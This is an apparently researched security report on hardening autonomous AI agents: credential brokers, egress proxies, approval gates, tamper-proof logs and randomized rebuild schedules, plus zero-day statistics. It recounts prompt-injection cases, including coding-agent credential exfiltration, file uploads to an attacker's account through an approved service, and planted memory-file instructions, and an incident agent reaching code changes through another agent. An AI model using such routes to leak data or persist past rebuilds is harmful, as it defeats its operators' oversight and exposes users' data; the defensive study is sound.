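
Common practice falls short of this. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes agents and tools that identify themselves with fixed secrets and call one another without passing on any user's identity. Some of the tools behind them rely on shared tokens with broad access. A tool that receives such a call can check that the token is valid, but it can't determine who asked for the work or whether that person was allowed to request it.

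### Credentials the agent never holds

A standing token with broad access is probably the most valuable thing on the coding agent's machine. The alternative is to issue credentials for one task at a time. In the sequence OpenAI describes, the company first creates a task token, which ties the job to the agent's runtime and to the person or system that requested it. The harness then exchanges this token for a short-lived one that allows only one kind of action on one resource. For example, the coding agent might receive a token that lets it push to one branch of one repository for 15 minutes.

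An agent can leak any credential it can read. Forkast describes how a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a malicious prompt. The agent read the stored cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address, and the attack succeeded in 24 of 25 retries. Training the model to distrust web pages and files would not have helped, because the instruction came from its user. Anthropic argues that the reliable remedy is to keep credentials out of the agent's sandbox.

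A credential broker makes this possible. It is a separate service that holds the secrets and issues or applies them on the agent's behalf. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a broker that handles code changes for the web version of Claude Code:

1. The agent sends its change to the broker, using a limited credential made for that purpose.
2. The broker checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether the change goes to the permitted branch.
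3. The broker attaches the real access token, outside the sandbox, and forwards the request to the code-hosting service GitHub.

An attacker who has taken over the sandbox can push a malicious change to the permitted branch, but never sees the GitHub token.

The broker has to control where the request goes. McKerchar warns that if the broker adds the secret to whatever request the agent has written, a compromised agent can send the request, and the secret with it, to the attacker's server. A sealed tool prevents this because the agent only chooses a named operation and fills in the parameters, while the broker writes the request and sends it to a fixed address. This is less flexible, because somebody has to define each operation in advance and the agent can't explore an unfamiliar service. McKerchar found no single project that provides the whole arrangement.

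A broker also keeps the secrets in one place, which makes it an attractive target, so it should run on a machine the agent can't modify and have as few features as possible. Like formal verification, it doesn't prevent misuse of the operations it permits, such as publishing private code in a comment.

### Controlling where data can go

Egress control restricts which outside addresses a machine may contact. Usually, all traffic leaves through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure or bypass, and the proxy connects only to listed destinations. Clinton considers this the strongest control against prompt injection. An attacker who has taken control of the agent still has to send the data out, and can't if every reachable address belongs to an organisation that the company chose.

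The reasoning fails when the attacker also has an account with an approved service. InfoQ reports that an outside researcher showed this with Claude Cowork. A malicious file supplied an attacker's access key and caused Claude to upload the user's files to the attacker's account through Anthropic's own file-storage interface. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the approved list. Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts only the session token issued to the virtual machine, so an upload with anyone else's key fails.

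The coding agent has the same problem, since the site that hosts the company's code also hosts other people's. If a rule allows any connection to the site's address, a compromised agent could push private code to a repository the attacker owns. The rule also has to specify the account and repository. The company must also account for public replies to bug reports, where the agent could leak information to the attacker without making any unusual connection.

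Strict lists conflict with some of the work people want from agents. An agent that does open-ended research can't know in advance which sites it will need, and every new integration requires a change to the list. McKerchar suggests that organisations start by logging outbound traffic, then add alerts for large uploads and newly registered domains. An alert may come only after data has leaked, so alerts are a poor substitute for blocking where the agent handles secrets. The coding agent can work with a short list if the company keeps an internal copy of the packages it needs.

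### Approval, logs and shutdown

An approval gate blocks an action until a person or system independent of the agent permits it. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can finish before that decision. For the coding agent, this could be a release that reaches customers or only a proposed change, depending on whether the repository enforces review before a merge. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource and the destination, because they can learn little from the name of a familiar service. Approval also comes too late to prevent some harm. By the time a gate blocks an outgoing message, the agent may already have read a confidential file, whose contents might leave by another route.

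People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. McKerchar would approve safe, frequent actions automatically and ask a person to review only rare, irreversible ones. The person should confirm with something the agent can't imitate, such as a passkey on a phone. Changes to the agent's own tools, credentials and permitted destinations need the same protection, because an injected instruction could otherwise expand the agent's powers for every later task. For the worst outcomes, Clinton suggests removing the action from the agent's tools altogether. For example, an operator worried about the agent deleting a database can withhold the delete operation, but this only works if the agent can't reach the database through a browser or command line.

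Clinton also describes an incident-response agent at Anthropic that did more than its operators expected. The agent could read production logs, post in the company's chat and draft documents. In November 2025 the team replaced its model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any person had arrived and asked another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A human reviewed the fix before it went live. Clinton fairly counts this as a success for the controls. But the agent obtained a code change without access to code, so operators who estimate an agent's blast radius from its list of tools should also include the other agents it can contact.

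Logs also need protection from the agent. If the coding agent's log is a file on its own machine, the attacker's code can edit it. The company should send entries immediately to another system, where the agent's account can add records but can't change or delete them. OpenAI lists what to record, including who started the task, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. A captured agent can still send false entries about itself, so records from the broker, the egress proxy and the repository are more trustworthy than the harness's own. McKerchar would also log every write to the agent's memory as a security event, which could help investigators trace a planted instruction to the session that wrote it.

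When something goes wrong, the company has to stop the agent and revoke its authority, which OpenAI treats as separate operations. Deleting the virtual machine stops the attacker's code there, but a token the attacker has copied still works. Revoking the token doesn't stop a job that is already running. Turning off the broker stops it from issuing new tokens, but existing ones remain valid until they expire or somebody revokes them. The company therefore has to do all three, then look for lasting effects such as an unfamiliar branch or a test server that is still running.

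Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute finding that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider, which is far too slow for software that can act within seconds. Clinton recommends preparing a switch that turns off everything, along with narrower ones, such as a switch that disables writing through a single connector. A team that can only shut down every agent at once may hesitate to do so on suspicion alone.

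### The same attack on two deployments

Suppose the malicious archive arrives again, and the attacker's code runs under the coding agent's account. In one deployment, the agent holds an administrator's cloud key and a repository token that never expires and can write to all the company's code. Its machine can contact any address. In the other deployment, the company has applied the controls described above. A broker handles access to the repository and the cloud account, the agent works on one branch at a time, and a person must approve every merge and public comment.

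| The attacker can | With broad standing credentials | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Read | All private code, everything in the cloud account, support tickets, the memory file and both secrets | The current repository, the tickets and test data the agent may use, and the memory file |
| Change | Any repository, and any server or setting in the cloud account | One branch, temporary test servers and the memory file |
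| Send | Anything readable, to any address | Small amounts of data hidden in requests to approved services, and whatever a careless reviewer lets through in a comment |
| Do after the company deletes the machine | Keep using both secrets until somebody revokes them | Benefit from malicious code in the branch or text in a saved memory file, if nobody notices it |

In the second deployment, the attacker can still read one repository's source code, which may be valuable, and may get a subtle flaw in the proposed fix through review. If the company keeps all its code in a single repository, restricting the agent to one repository hides none of it, and only the limits on what the agent can change and send remain useful.

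### Impossible or merely tedious

Anthropic's guide includes a test for comparing security controls, which Hardt (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*: "does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?" Rate limits, unusual port numbers and codes sent by text message only slow an attacker down. Automated attackers can repeat an attempt with little effort, so Anthropic prefers controls that remove a capability, for example by eliminating a network path. By this standard, a broker that keeps the repository token off the agent's machine is better than an instruction to guard the token.

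Hardt accepts the test and argues that Anthropic's own baseline, a short-lived token with narrow permissions, fails it. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) notes that even the lowest tier requires such a token and that Anthropic regards fixed keys as a known gap, even if the operator replaces them regularly. But these tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so an attacker can steal one and use it before it expires. If the coding agent's token lasts 15 minutes, expiry limits what the attacker can do with it, but a script still has ample time to copy the repository and push a malicious change.

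Hardt's remedy is proof of possession. The agent signs each request with a private key that can't leave its machine. The service checks the signature, so a copied request or token is useless without the key. Hardt favours AAuth, a protocol that builds on such signatures.

One reply to this objection is that the usefulness of expiry depends on the attack. Expiry prevents an attacker from using a token the day after stealing it, and it protects against old tokens in forgotten logs and backups. This may be why Anthropic, according to the compliance company Sprinto, includes expiring tokens among the controls that pass. Expiry does little against an attacker who is on the machine now.

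Another reply is that a signing key doesn't stop a live attacker either. Someone who controls the coding agent's machine can't take the key elsewhere, but can use it to sign malicious requests while they control the machine. Proof of possession confines the attack to that machine, so the company can end it by shutting the machine down. This is an improvement, but until the shutdown the attacker can still abuse any action the agent is permitted to take.

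A broker achieves much the same with ordinary bearer tokens, because the real token stays outside the agent's reach. This is more practical when a service doesn't support signed requests. The agent still needs to identify itself to the broker, and if it uses a bearer token to do so, the broker should accept that token only from the agent's machine. Anthropic's higher tiers are also closer to Hardt's position, with mutual certificate checks and then credentials bound to hardware.

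*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* questions the test on the grounds that attackers who use AI models have to pay for them and have limited budgets. Friction may therefore still deter an attacker who has easier targets, though it is less likely to deter one who wants this company's code in particular. Applied strictly, the test would also reject logs and human approval, which don't make any attack impossible but help the company notice an attack and limit the damage. The test is more useful for choosing between two ways of protecting the same secret than for deciding which controls to have.

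Hardt considers a different gap more serious. Anthropic's framework mostly gives an agent permission to use a tool, then checks the details of each call for anything malformed or suspicious. Hardt would make those details part of the permission. For example, an agent might be allowed to pay a particular supplier up to $3,000, once, before Friday. Anyone who stole a token or took over the agent could then do only what somebody had already approved. Anthropic's GitHub broker applies this idea to one detail, the branch. Extending it to the coding agent's other actions would mean deciding in advance which packages, servers and replies each bug report justifies, but the agent often discovers which ones it needs only while it works.

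## The case for rebuilding agents regularly

Isolation, credential brokers and egress control limit what an attacker can do with a compromised agent, but they don't remove the attacker. Someone who has taken over the coding agent unnoticed can read each morning's bug reports, try new requests on the broker and wait for a reviewer to make a mistake. If the operator acts only on alarms, a compromise that doesn't trigger one can continue indefinitely.

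If the operator rebuilds an agent on a schedule, whether or not anything looks wrong, an undetected compromise lasts only until the next rebuild, unless the attacker has left a foothold that survives it. The intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 lasted a median of 14 days, so a weekly rebuild would have cut at least half of those intrusions short if it had removed the attacker.

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), a mathematical study of stealthy attacks, points out that reinstalling a machine's software recovers control from an attacker who used a zero-day, while patching doesn't. Suppose an attacker enters the coding agent's machine through the archive library, and the company installs the library's fix a week later. The attacker's program keeps running until the company rebuilds the machine. The rebuild must also include the fix, because otherwise the attacker could get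 in again the same way.

### What each policy keeps between runs

Microsoft's OpenClaw guidance recommends rebuilding agents as a routine control. It advises operators to treat the environment as disposable, rotate the agent's credentials regularly, back up its state, reinstall regularly, and rebuild immediately if the agent behaves abnormally. Microsoft doesn't specify how often "regularly" is. It also advises operators to review the agent's saved instructions for unexpected standing rules, newly trusted sources and changes in behaviour between runs. Any of these could justify an unscheduled rebuild.

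OpenClaw's operators can make two kinds of backup. A copy of the workspace folder contains the agent's working state but no credentials. A copy of the whole OpenClaw directory also contains its tokens and credentials. This makes the agent easier to restore, but it also makes losing the backup more dangerous. Microsoft warns that the full copy may be unsuitable if the operator suspects someone has stolen the credentials. Restoring it could put the stolen credentials back into use.

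Some operators don't keep an environment long enough to need a rebuild schedule. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, which summarises guidance from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, recommends destroying each environment after its task, or else wiping and recreating it on a schedule. Its reason is that a long-running sandbox accumulates downloaded packages, generated scripts, cached tokens and leftover intellectual property. Regular wiping therefore also reduces what the next attacker would find.

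Cloudflare's Moltworker applies the per-task approach to OpenClaw. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine that lasts only as long as the task, and a new one takes one to two minutes to start. The agent loses everything at each restart unless the operator attaches encrypted storage, which preserves conversation history and the list of paired devices. VentureBeat recommends running it without storage for a pure security evaluation, and advises anyone who attaches storage to check whether it preserves data that should have disappeared.

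| Policy | When the environment ends | What the next one receives |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, workspace backup | At a regular reinstall, or at once after an anomaly | Working state, including saved instructions |
| Microsoft, full backup | At a regular reinstall, or at once after an anomaly | Working state, tokens and credentials |
| Moltworker without storage | When the task ends | Nothing from the old environment |
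| Moltworker with storage | When the task ends | Conversation history and device pairings |
| Scheduled wipe of a long-running sandbox | At a set interval | Whatever the operator chooses to restore |

A full rebuild also erases what an agent has learned. Without its memory file, the coding agent would have to work out the project's layout again for every bug report and might repeat fixes that had already failed. But the same file can carry an attacker's instructions. VentureBeat reports that researchers at the firm Giskard got agents to add such instructions to a file in their own workspace and then wait for commands from an outside server. Microsoft's workspace backup contains no credentials, but it would still preserve that file.

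The per-task policy suits work with a clear end. A bug report has one, so the company could give each report its own virtual machine. An agent that watches a support queue all day has no obvious end to its task, and a research task might last three weeks. In those cases the operator also needs a time limit, or the per-task environment becomes a long-running one.

### From proactive recovery to "rotate, repave, repair"

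Research on systems that regain control after an attack is much older than AI agents. Early work on secure distributed computing assumed that an attacker could corrupt only a limited share of the computers over a network's entire lifetime. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) studied an attacker who moves between machines, controlling only a limited share of them at any moment, but who may eventually have controlled them all.

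The network's machines recover by rebooting from read-only memory, which an attacker can't change. Each machine also receives fresh random numbers, since an attacker who had copied the old ones could predict its later secrets. The network splits its stored data into shares held by different machines, which regularly replace the shares and erase the old ones. An attacker who steals a few shares this week and a few next week therefore can't combine them. Rotating an agent's credentials when it is rebuilt similarly makes any credentials stolen earlier useless.

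Ostrovsky and Yung assumed that defenders could detect infections as fast as they spread. *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov, 2000) dropped this assumption. Its system runs several copies of a service, called replicas, and accepts an answer only when enough of them agree. Because a corrupted replica may behave correctly while the attacker waits to corrupt others, the system periodically recovers every replica, even if it shows no sign of a fault. The system can withstand any number of corrupted replicas over its lifetime, as long as fewer than a third become corrupted within one window of vulnerability. In experiments, a window of 2 to 10 minutes had little effect on the speed of the service.

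To prevent an attacker from cancelling the recovery, Castro and Liskov used a hardware timer that regularly interrupts the machine and gives control to a small recovery program in read-only memory. Recovery also changes the replica's keys, because an attacker who knew the old ones could continue to impersonate it. The system staggers the recoveries so that the service stays available.

Most of this applies to an agent, but a recovering replica can compare its data with the other replicas' data and fetch correct copies of anything corrupt. The coding agent runs alone, so the company has no healthy majority to compare against when working out which lines of the memory file are genuine.

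Justin Smith, a security engineer at the software company Pivotal, brought the idea to commercial software operations with a three-part rule, set out in VMware's *The Three R's of Enterprise Security*: rotate, repave and repair. Rotating means replacing credentials, every few hours according to a later post on VMware's blog. Repaving means rebuilding servers and applications from a clean state, and repairing means patching known flaws quickly. In a 2016 talk reported in Jackson and Calcote's *Cloud Foundry's Security Strategy*, Smith argued against the common practice of avoiding changes to a system believed to be secure: "To get safer, you have to go faster". *The three Rs of security* (2018), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, explains that speed matters because an attacker with more time can do more damage.

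NIST has a corresponding control, SI-14, in its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. The control statement, reproduced in Cloudaware's *SI-14 Non-persistence*, requires chosen components to start in a known state and end after each session, at a frequency the organisation sets, or both. In its discussion of the control, available from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, NIST describes the main advantage as letting organisations refresh components without first determining whether a compromise has occurred. It recommends refreshing often enough to prevent an attack from spreading or having its intended effect.

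An enhancement to the control requires the software and data for each refresh to come from trusted sources, which would rule out a backup that the coding agent can overwrite. myctrl.tools' *SI-14(1) Refresh From Trusted Sources* lists write-once or read-only media and secure offline storage as examples of trusted sources.

### How the interval changes the attacker's time in control

A simple model shows what an operator gains by rebuilding more often. Suppose compromises arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per day, nobody detects them, and each lasts until the next rebuild. The operator rebuilds every *T* days. The probability that the agent is still clean *t* days after a rebuild is e^(−*rt*). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time the agent is clean, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of time it is compromised:

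share compromised = 1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

When *rT* is small, this is close to *rT*/2, because few intervals then contain a compromise. Those compromises happen halfway through the interval on average, leaving the attacker in control for the other half.

The table assumes one arrival per 100 days, so *r* = 0.01. This rate is illustrative because nobody has measured it for agents.

| Rebuild every | Share of time compromised | Compromises per year | Average length of each |
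|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 73.3% | 1.0 | 275 days |
| 30 days | 13.6% | 3.2 | 16 days |
| 7 days | 3.4% | 3.5 | 3.5 days |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 3.6 | 12 hours |

Moving from monthly to daily rebuilds reduces the attacker's time in control by about 96%. The number of compromises rises slightly, though, because a frequently rebuilt agent is more often clean when an attack arrives, and an attack on an already compromised agent doesn't count as a new compromise.

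Rebuilding therefore helps most against attacks that need continued access, such as reading every support ticket for a year or inserting flaws into many fixes. It helps much less against theft of the private repository, which takes only a few minutes. Even if the company rebuilt the coding agent every two hours, the attacker would capture it three or four times a year at this rate, for about an hour each time. The controls on credentials and outgoing traffic have to protect the repository during that hour.

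In the model, if hardening reduced the arrival rate to one per 1,000 days, monthly rebuilds would leave the agent compromised about 1.5% of the time, with about one compromise every three years. Weekly rebuilds without the extra hardening would leave it compromised 3.4% of the time, with 3.5 compromises a year. Prevention is therefore more valuable where a single theft would be serious, but a company can shorten its rebuild interval more easily than it can cut the number of flaws by 90%.

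These figures depend on each rebuild being clean and taking effect at once. If a foothold in the memory file survives, the compromise continues into the next interval and the formula understates the attacker's time. The figures also depend on nobody detecting the compromise, so they overstate the attacker's time if an operator with good monitoring ends some compromises early. With monthly rebuilds, the average compromise lasts 16 days, close to Mandiant's median of 14 days for ordinary intrusions. A monthly schedule might therefore add little in a typical case, although it would still cut short espionage that would have lasted for months.

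The most doubtful assumption is that attacks arrive at a constant rate, whatever has happened before. An attacker who has lost access knows that the agent is worth attacking and already has a method that works. The original malicious archive may still be attached to an open bug report, so the rebuilt agent could unpack it again the next morning. If an attacker returned one day after every rebuild, they would control the agent for 29 days out of 30 on a monthly schedule and six days out of seven on a weekly one.

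### An attacker who learns the schedule

Van Dijk and colleagues' game FlipIt replaces the constant rate with an attacker who chooses when to attack. A defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a computer or a password. Either can take control at any time by making a move, and each move has a cost. A move is a rebuild for the company with the coding agent and a successful attack for the attacker. Neither player learns of the other's move when it happens.

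Each player wants a high payoff, which is the share of time in control minus the cost of moving:

payoff = share of time in control − (cost per move × moves per day)

The game measures the burden of an action in days of control. Rating a rebuild at half a day means the company would accept half a day of attacker control to avoid doing one.

In the simplest version, both players move at fixed intervals but start at random times, so neither can predict when the other will move. Suppose the company rebuilds every *T* days and the attacker attacks less often, every *A* days. The probability that an attack falls between two consecutive rebuilds is *T*/*A*. On average, it comes halfway through that interval, so the attacker controls the agent for *T*/(2*A*) of the time. This is the earlier approximation *rT*/2, with *r* = 1/*A*.

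Van Dijk and colleagues calculated the equilibrium, the pair of intervals at which neither player can gain by changing only their own interval. If a rebuild costs *k*₀ and an attack costs a larger amount *k*₁, the company rebuilds every 2*k*₁ days and the attacker attacks every 2*k*₁²/*k*₀ days. For example, if a rebuild costs half a day and an attack costs five days, the company rebuilds every 10 days and the attacker attacks every 100.

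The attacker then controls the agent 5% of the time, but its attacks cost the equivalent of 5 days of control every 100 days, so its payoff is zero. The company controls the agent 95% of the time and its rebuilds also cost the equivalent of 5 days of control every 100 days, so its payoff is 0.9. In equilibrium, the player whose moves cost more always gets zero, so the company would gain nothing if a rebuild cost more than an attack. When the costs are equal, neither player gains anything.

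Quicker rebuilds make it worthwhile to rebuild more often. If attacks come at a fixed rate *r*, the company's best interval between rebuilds is approximately √(2*k*₀/*r*), which is 10 days in the example. If automation cut a rebuild from half a day to about seven minutes, the best interval would be one day. In the follow-up paper *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues single out virtual machines as a way to make rebuilds quicker, since an operator can restore one from a clean image in a couple of minutes.

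A fixed schedule is a much weaker defence if the attacker can learn it. If the company rebuilds every ten days, the attacker can compromise the agent just after each rebuild and keep control for almost the whole interval. Each attack still costs the equivalent of five days of control but now gains nearly ten, so the attacker's payoff is about 0.5. The company controls the agent almost none of the time and still pays for the rebuilds. To make these attacks unprofitable, it would have to rebuild more often than every five days, whereas an interval just under ten days would be enough if the attacker couldn't learn the schedule.

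An attacker could easily learn the coding agent's schedule. Code running on the virtual machine can read when the machine started, and a stolen token stops working when the company rotates it. Even an outsider might notice that the agent stops answering bug reports for a few minutes every Sunday night.

The company can make the next rebuild unpredictable by drawing each interval from an exponential distribution. The chance of a rebuild in the next hour is then always the same, so knowing when the last one happened doesn't help an attacker. If the intervals average 10 days, van Dijk and colleagues' formulas show that the attacker's best response is to attack about every 17 days, which gives the attacker control about 48% of the time. That is much better for the company than losing control almost completely, but still a poor result. If the intervals average five days or less, the attacker does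 best by not attacking at all.

Purely random intervals are awkward to operate, since some last only minutes and about 5% are more than three times the average. Van Dijk and colleagues also simulated a schedule with a fixed wait followed by a random one, which raised the defender's payoff by 15% to 140% compared with purely random intervals, depending on the costs. A company might also want a maximum interval, though an attacker who knew it could predict the rebuild more easily as the maximum approached.

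Bowers and colleagues applied the same reasoning to credentials. Many organisations make employees change their passwords every 90 days. An attacker who has stolen a password can find out when it changes by trying to log in, then steal the new one and keep it for most of the next 90 days. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend changing passwords at random intervals.

They also estimate how much the defender saves by hiding the schedule. In their example, an attacker spends $10,000 to steal a company's 10,000 keys and earns $4 per key per year from them. The attacker needs three months of access to recover the cost, so the company can make the attack unprofitable by replacing the keys slightly more often than that, even if the attacker knows the schedule. If the attacker doesn't know it, replacing the keys every six months is enough, because an attacker who steals them at a random time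 has access for only half the interval on average. At $1 per replacement, hiding the schedule reduces the company's cost from $4 to $2 per key per year.

One of their suggestions for hiding the schedule is not to log when a system was cleaned. An agent's operator needs those records to investigate incidents, so it would be better to store them on a system the agent can't read.

FlipIt fits some attacks on agents poorly. Van Dijk and colleagues intended it for attackers who want lasting control, not for those with a one-time mission such as copying a repository. The model also assumes that every attack costs the attacker the same amount. The first attack on the coding agent may require an expensive zero-day, but the second may require only the same archive and a new bug report. Once attacks are that cheap, no practical rebuild schedule can make them unprofitable, so the company has to fix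 the archive library, replace it or stop opening attachments.

### A rebuild procedure for the coding agent

To prepare for a rebuild, the company should create a machine image on a system that the agent can't reach. The image contains the operating system, the harness, approved skills, tool-server settings and pinned packages, and the company stores it where the agent's account can't change it. The company also needs a scheduler outside the agent's machine, because an attacker who controls the machine could disable one that runs on it. Castro and Liskov used a hardware timer for the same reason.

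A rebuild could then go as follows:

1. The scheduler picks a random time and stops sending the agent new bug reports. The agent has half an hour to finish its current one. After that the scheduler stops it anyway, because a compromised agent could delay indefinitely.
2. The scheduler cuts off the machine's network access and copies out unfinished fixes and the memory file. If there has been an alarm, it also saves the disk, since deleting the machine destroys evidence.
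3. The company revokes the repository token and the cloud key, ends any open sessions and deletes the test servers the agent started.
4. The scheduler deletes the virtual machine and its disk.
5. It starts a new virtual machine from the current image, which includes the fixes that the company has approved since the last rebuild.
6. The company checks that the repository and the cloud account reject the old credentials, then issues new ones to the new machine.
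7. A reviewer approves the parts of the memory file to restore. Skills, settings and scheduled jobs come only from the image.
8. The agent works through a harmless test report, and the scheduler confirms that the machine can't reach a forbidden address. The agent then returns to work.

The procedure includes rotating credentials because copied tokens remain valid after the machine is deleted. If the company issued new credentials before deleting the old machine, an attacker on that machine might be able to copy them. Restoring credentials from a backup would be no better. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extended FlipIt to systems with several resources that an attacker can target. The coding agent has at least three: the machine, the credentials and the memory file. A company that regains the machine but leaves the attacker with a valid token has recovered only part of the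 agent.

A credential broker simplifies the rotation. The agent's machine holds only the credential that identifies it to the broker, so the company can replace that credential at every rebuild and rotate the real repository and cloud keys separately. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* describes a similar arrangement in Gondolin, a tool for running small virtual machines. The virtual machine holds only placeholders, and Gondolin substitutes the real keys in requests as they leave the machine.

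Reviewing the memory file is the hardest step to automate. The company can make the review easier by storing approved versions in a separate repository, so that the reviewer sees only the lines the agent has added since the last rebuild. After one day there may be five new lines, but after a month there could be hundreds, and a reviewer is more likely to miss a planted instruction among them. If nobody has time for a review, the company can restore the last approved version and lose the newer notes.

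The best policy for this agent is probably to start a new virtual machine for each bug report. The reports are separate tasks, a new machine can start within minutes, and code that arrives with one report can't stay on the machine and interfere with the next. The scheduler would run the procedure after every report, without the random delay. The reviewer could check the memory file once a day, with each new machine receiving the last approved version until then.

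The tool server, the broker and the egress proxy would still run continuously, so an attacker who captured one of them could keep control of it however often the agent machines were rebuilt. The company should therefore rebuild these services too, at random intervals of a few days, and stagger the rebuilds so that the services aren't all offline at once.

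## Whether hardening stops zero-day exploits

Operators cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported. Defenders disagree about how many such flaws an attacker can reach in a hardened system. Those who put prevention first argue that a small, well-configured system exposes few of them. Others argue that even a careful deployment exposes enough that the operator should plan for a break-in.

A rough calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose an outsider can reach *n* components of an agent, and each has a probability *p* of letting in an attacker with a zero-day in a given year. If the components fail independently, the probability of at least one successful attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that is 18% a year for 20 components and 5% for five. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p* for agents. Hardening lowers *n* by removing components and *p* by restricting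 them, but *n* can't fall to zero for the coding agent, which has to open strangers' bug reports.

### What good configuration stops

Some attacks fail even on unpatched systems. In May 2026, an attacker let an AI agent running the DeepSeek model choose its own targets, and researchers at Palo Alto Networks later recovered the records. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026), the agent listed 84 servers running Langflow, a program for building AI agents, and found one with a vulnerable version. The attack failed because the server neither logged visitors in automatically nor offered a usable public workflow. The agent then tried n8n, a workflow automation program, and found three servers with vulnerable versions. One exposed the kind of form the attack needed, but its forms required a login.

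These were known flaws, but the login requirement would have worked equally well against a zero-day in the same place, because it kept the attacker from reaching the faulty code.

Hardening doesn't stop a zero-day exploit when the flaw is in login code or anything else a stranger can reach before logging in. In November 2025, Amazon disclosed that an attacker had used zero-days of this kind in two products that control access to company networks, Cisco's Identity Services Engine and Citrix NetScaler. Amazon's security chief CJ Moses, quoted in The Hacker News' *Amazon Uncovers Attacks Exploited Cisco ISE and Citrix NetScaler as Zero-Day Flaws* (2025), said that "even well-configured and meticulously maintained systems can be affected". A firewall can still protect a management page that only staff need, but not a gateway that has to accept connections from the internet.

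Charrier and colleagues advise defenders to prepare for "when, not if". They point out that exploited flaws are the most common way in among the intrusions Mandiant investigates, ahead of stolen credentials and phishing. But that category includes known flaws, so the ranking doesn't show how many intrusions would have succeeded against a fully patched system.

### How many zero-days attackers use

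Charrier and colleagues counted 100 zero-days exploited in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, has the most recent count. Attackers used an average of 11 zero-days a month from January to August 2026, up from eight a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). That is about 88 in eight months, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

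Much of the increase came in August, and one unusual month isn't enough to establish a trend. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) puts the August figure at 22, so the other seven months averaged about nine.

Attackers exploit few of the flaws that are disclosed, but many of those they do exploit are zero-days. Google saw attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. That came to 18 flaws a month, of which 11 were zero-days. This is consistent with the claim that most intrusions use known flaws or weak settings, because Google counts flaws rather than victims. A spy may use a zero-day against a few chosen organisations, while criminals may use one known flaw against thousands.

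The targets matter more to an agent's operator than the total. Of the 90 zero-days in 2025, 39 were in operating systems and 21 in security and networking products. Browsers accounted for fewer than 10%, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser hardening works, although they add that attackers have also become better at hiding. Programs that unpack archives are a target too. In July 2025, criminals and at least one other group used CVE-2025-8088, a zero-day in the archive program WinRAR. (A CVE number is the public identifier of a disclosed flaw.)

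These counts include only attacks that somebody discovered and disclosed. They miss the most careful attackers and probably understate attacks on poorly monitored devices such as routers. Investigators also keep finding old cases, so the count for a given year may rise later. A higher count can therefore mean more attacks or better detection, and Google's figures alone can't separate the two.

### What a negative time to exploitation means

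Time to exploitation is the interval between the release of a flaw's patch and the first known attack using the flaw. Some analysts count from the flaw's public disclosure instead. A negative value means that the attack came first. In October 2026, for example, Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP2Shell flaw four days before its disclosure, according to Moses. Measured from disclosure, the interval is −4 days, or more negative if an earlier attack went unnoticed.

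Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's average time from patch to exploitation was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Kutscher concludes that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. The average alone can't show this. If attackers exploit five flaws 10 days after the patch and a sixth 92 days before it, the mean is −7 days, yet an operator who patched within a week would have been in time for five of the six.

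Other firms measure different intervals and get very different results.

| Source | Interval measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, reported by Help Net Security | Patch to first known exploitation | Mean of −1 day in 2024 and about −7 days in 2025 |
| VulnCheck, a firm that tracks exploited flaws | Publication of the CVE to known exploitation | Median of 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
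| Rapid7, a security vendor | Publication to listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws | Median down from 8.5 to 5.0 days and mean from 61.0 to 28.5 days in 2025 |

The VulnCheck figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. VulnCheck recorded nearly 500 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, a third of them in software for managing websites. Rapid7 used a government list, and officials may add a flaw to it well after the first attack. Both series show attackers getting faster, but neither supports a single figure for how long an operator has to respond.

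VulnCheck also reports that exploitation began on or before the day of CVE publication in 28.93% of cases in 2025 and 23.43% in the first half of 2026. Google's monthly averages imply that zero-days made up a much higher share of exploited flaws, but that share also fell, from about 76% to 61%. Attackers used more zero-days in 2026, but their use of already disclosed flaws grew faster.

These measurements all leave out flaws that nobody has exploited, so they don't describe the typical flaw. There may also have been attacks before the first known one, which would make the true interval shorter. Any series that groups flaws by the year they were disclosed has the opposite bias. A flaw disclosed in 2025 and first exploited in 2027 isn't in the 2025 average yet, so the intervals for recent years look shorter than they will once the slower cases are counted.

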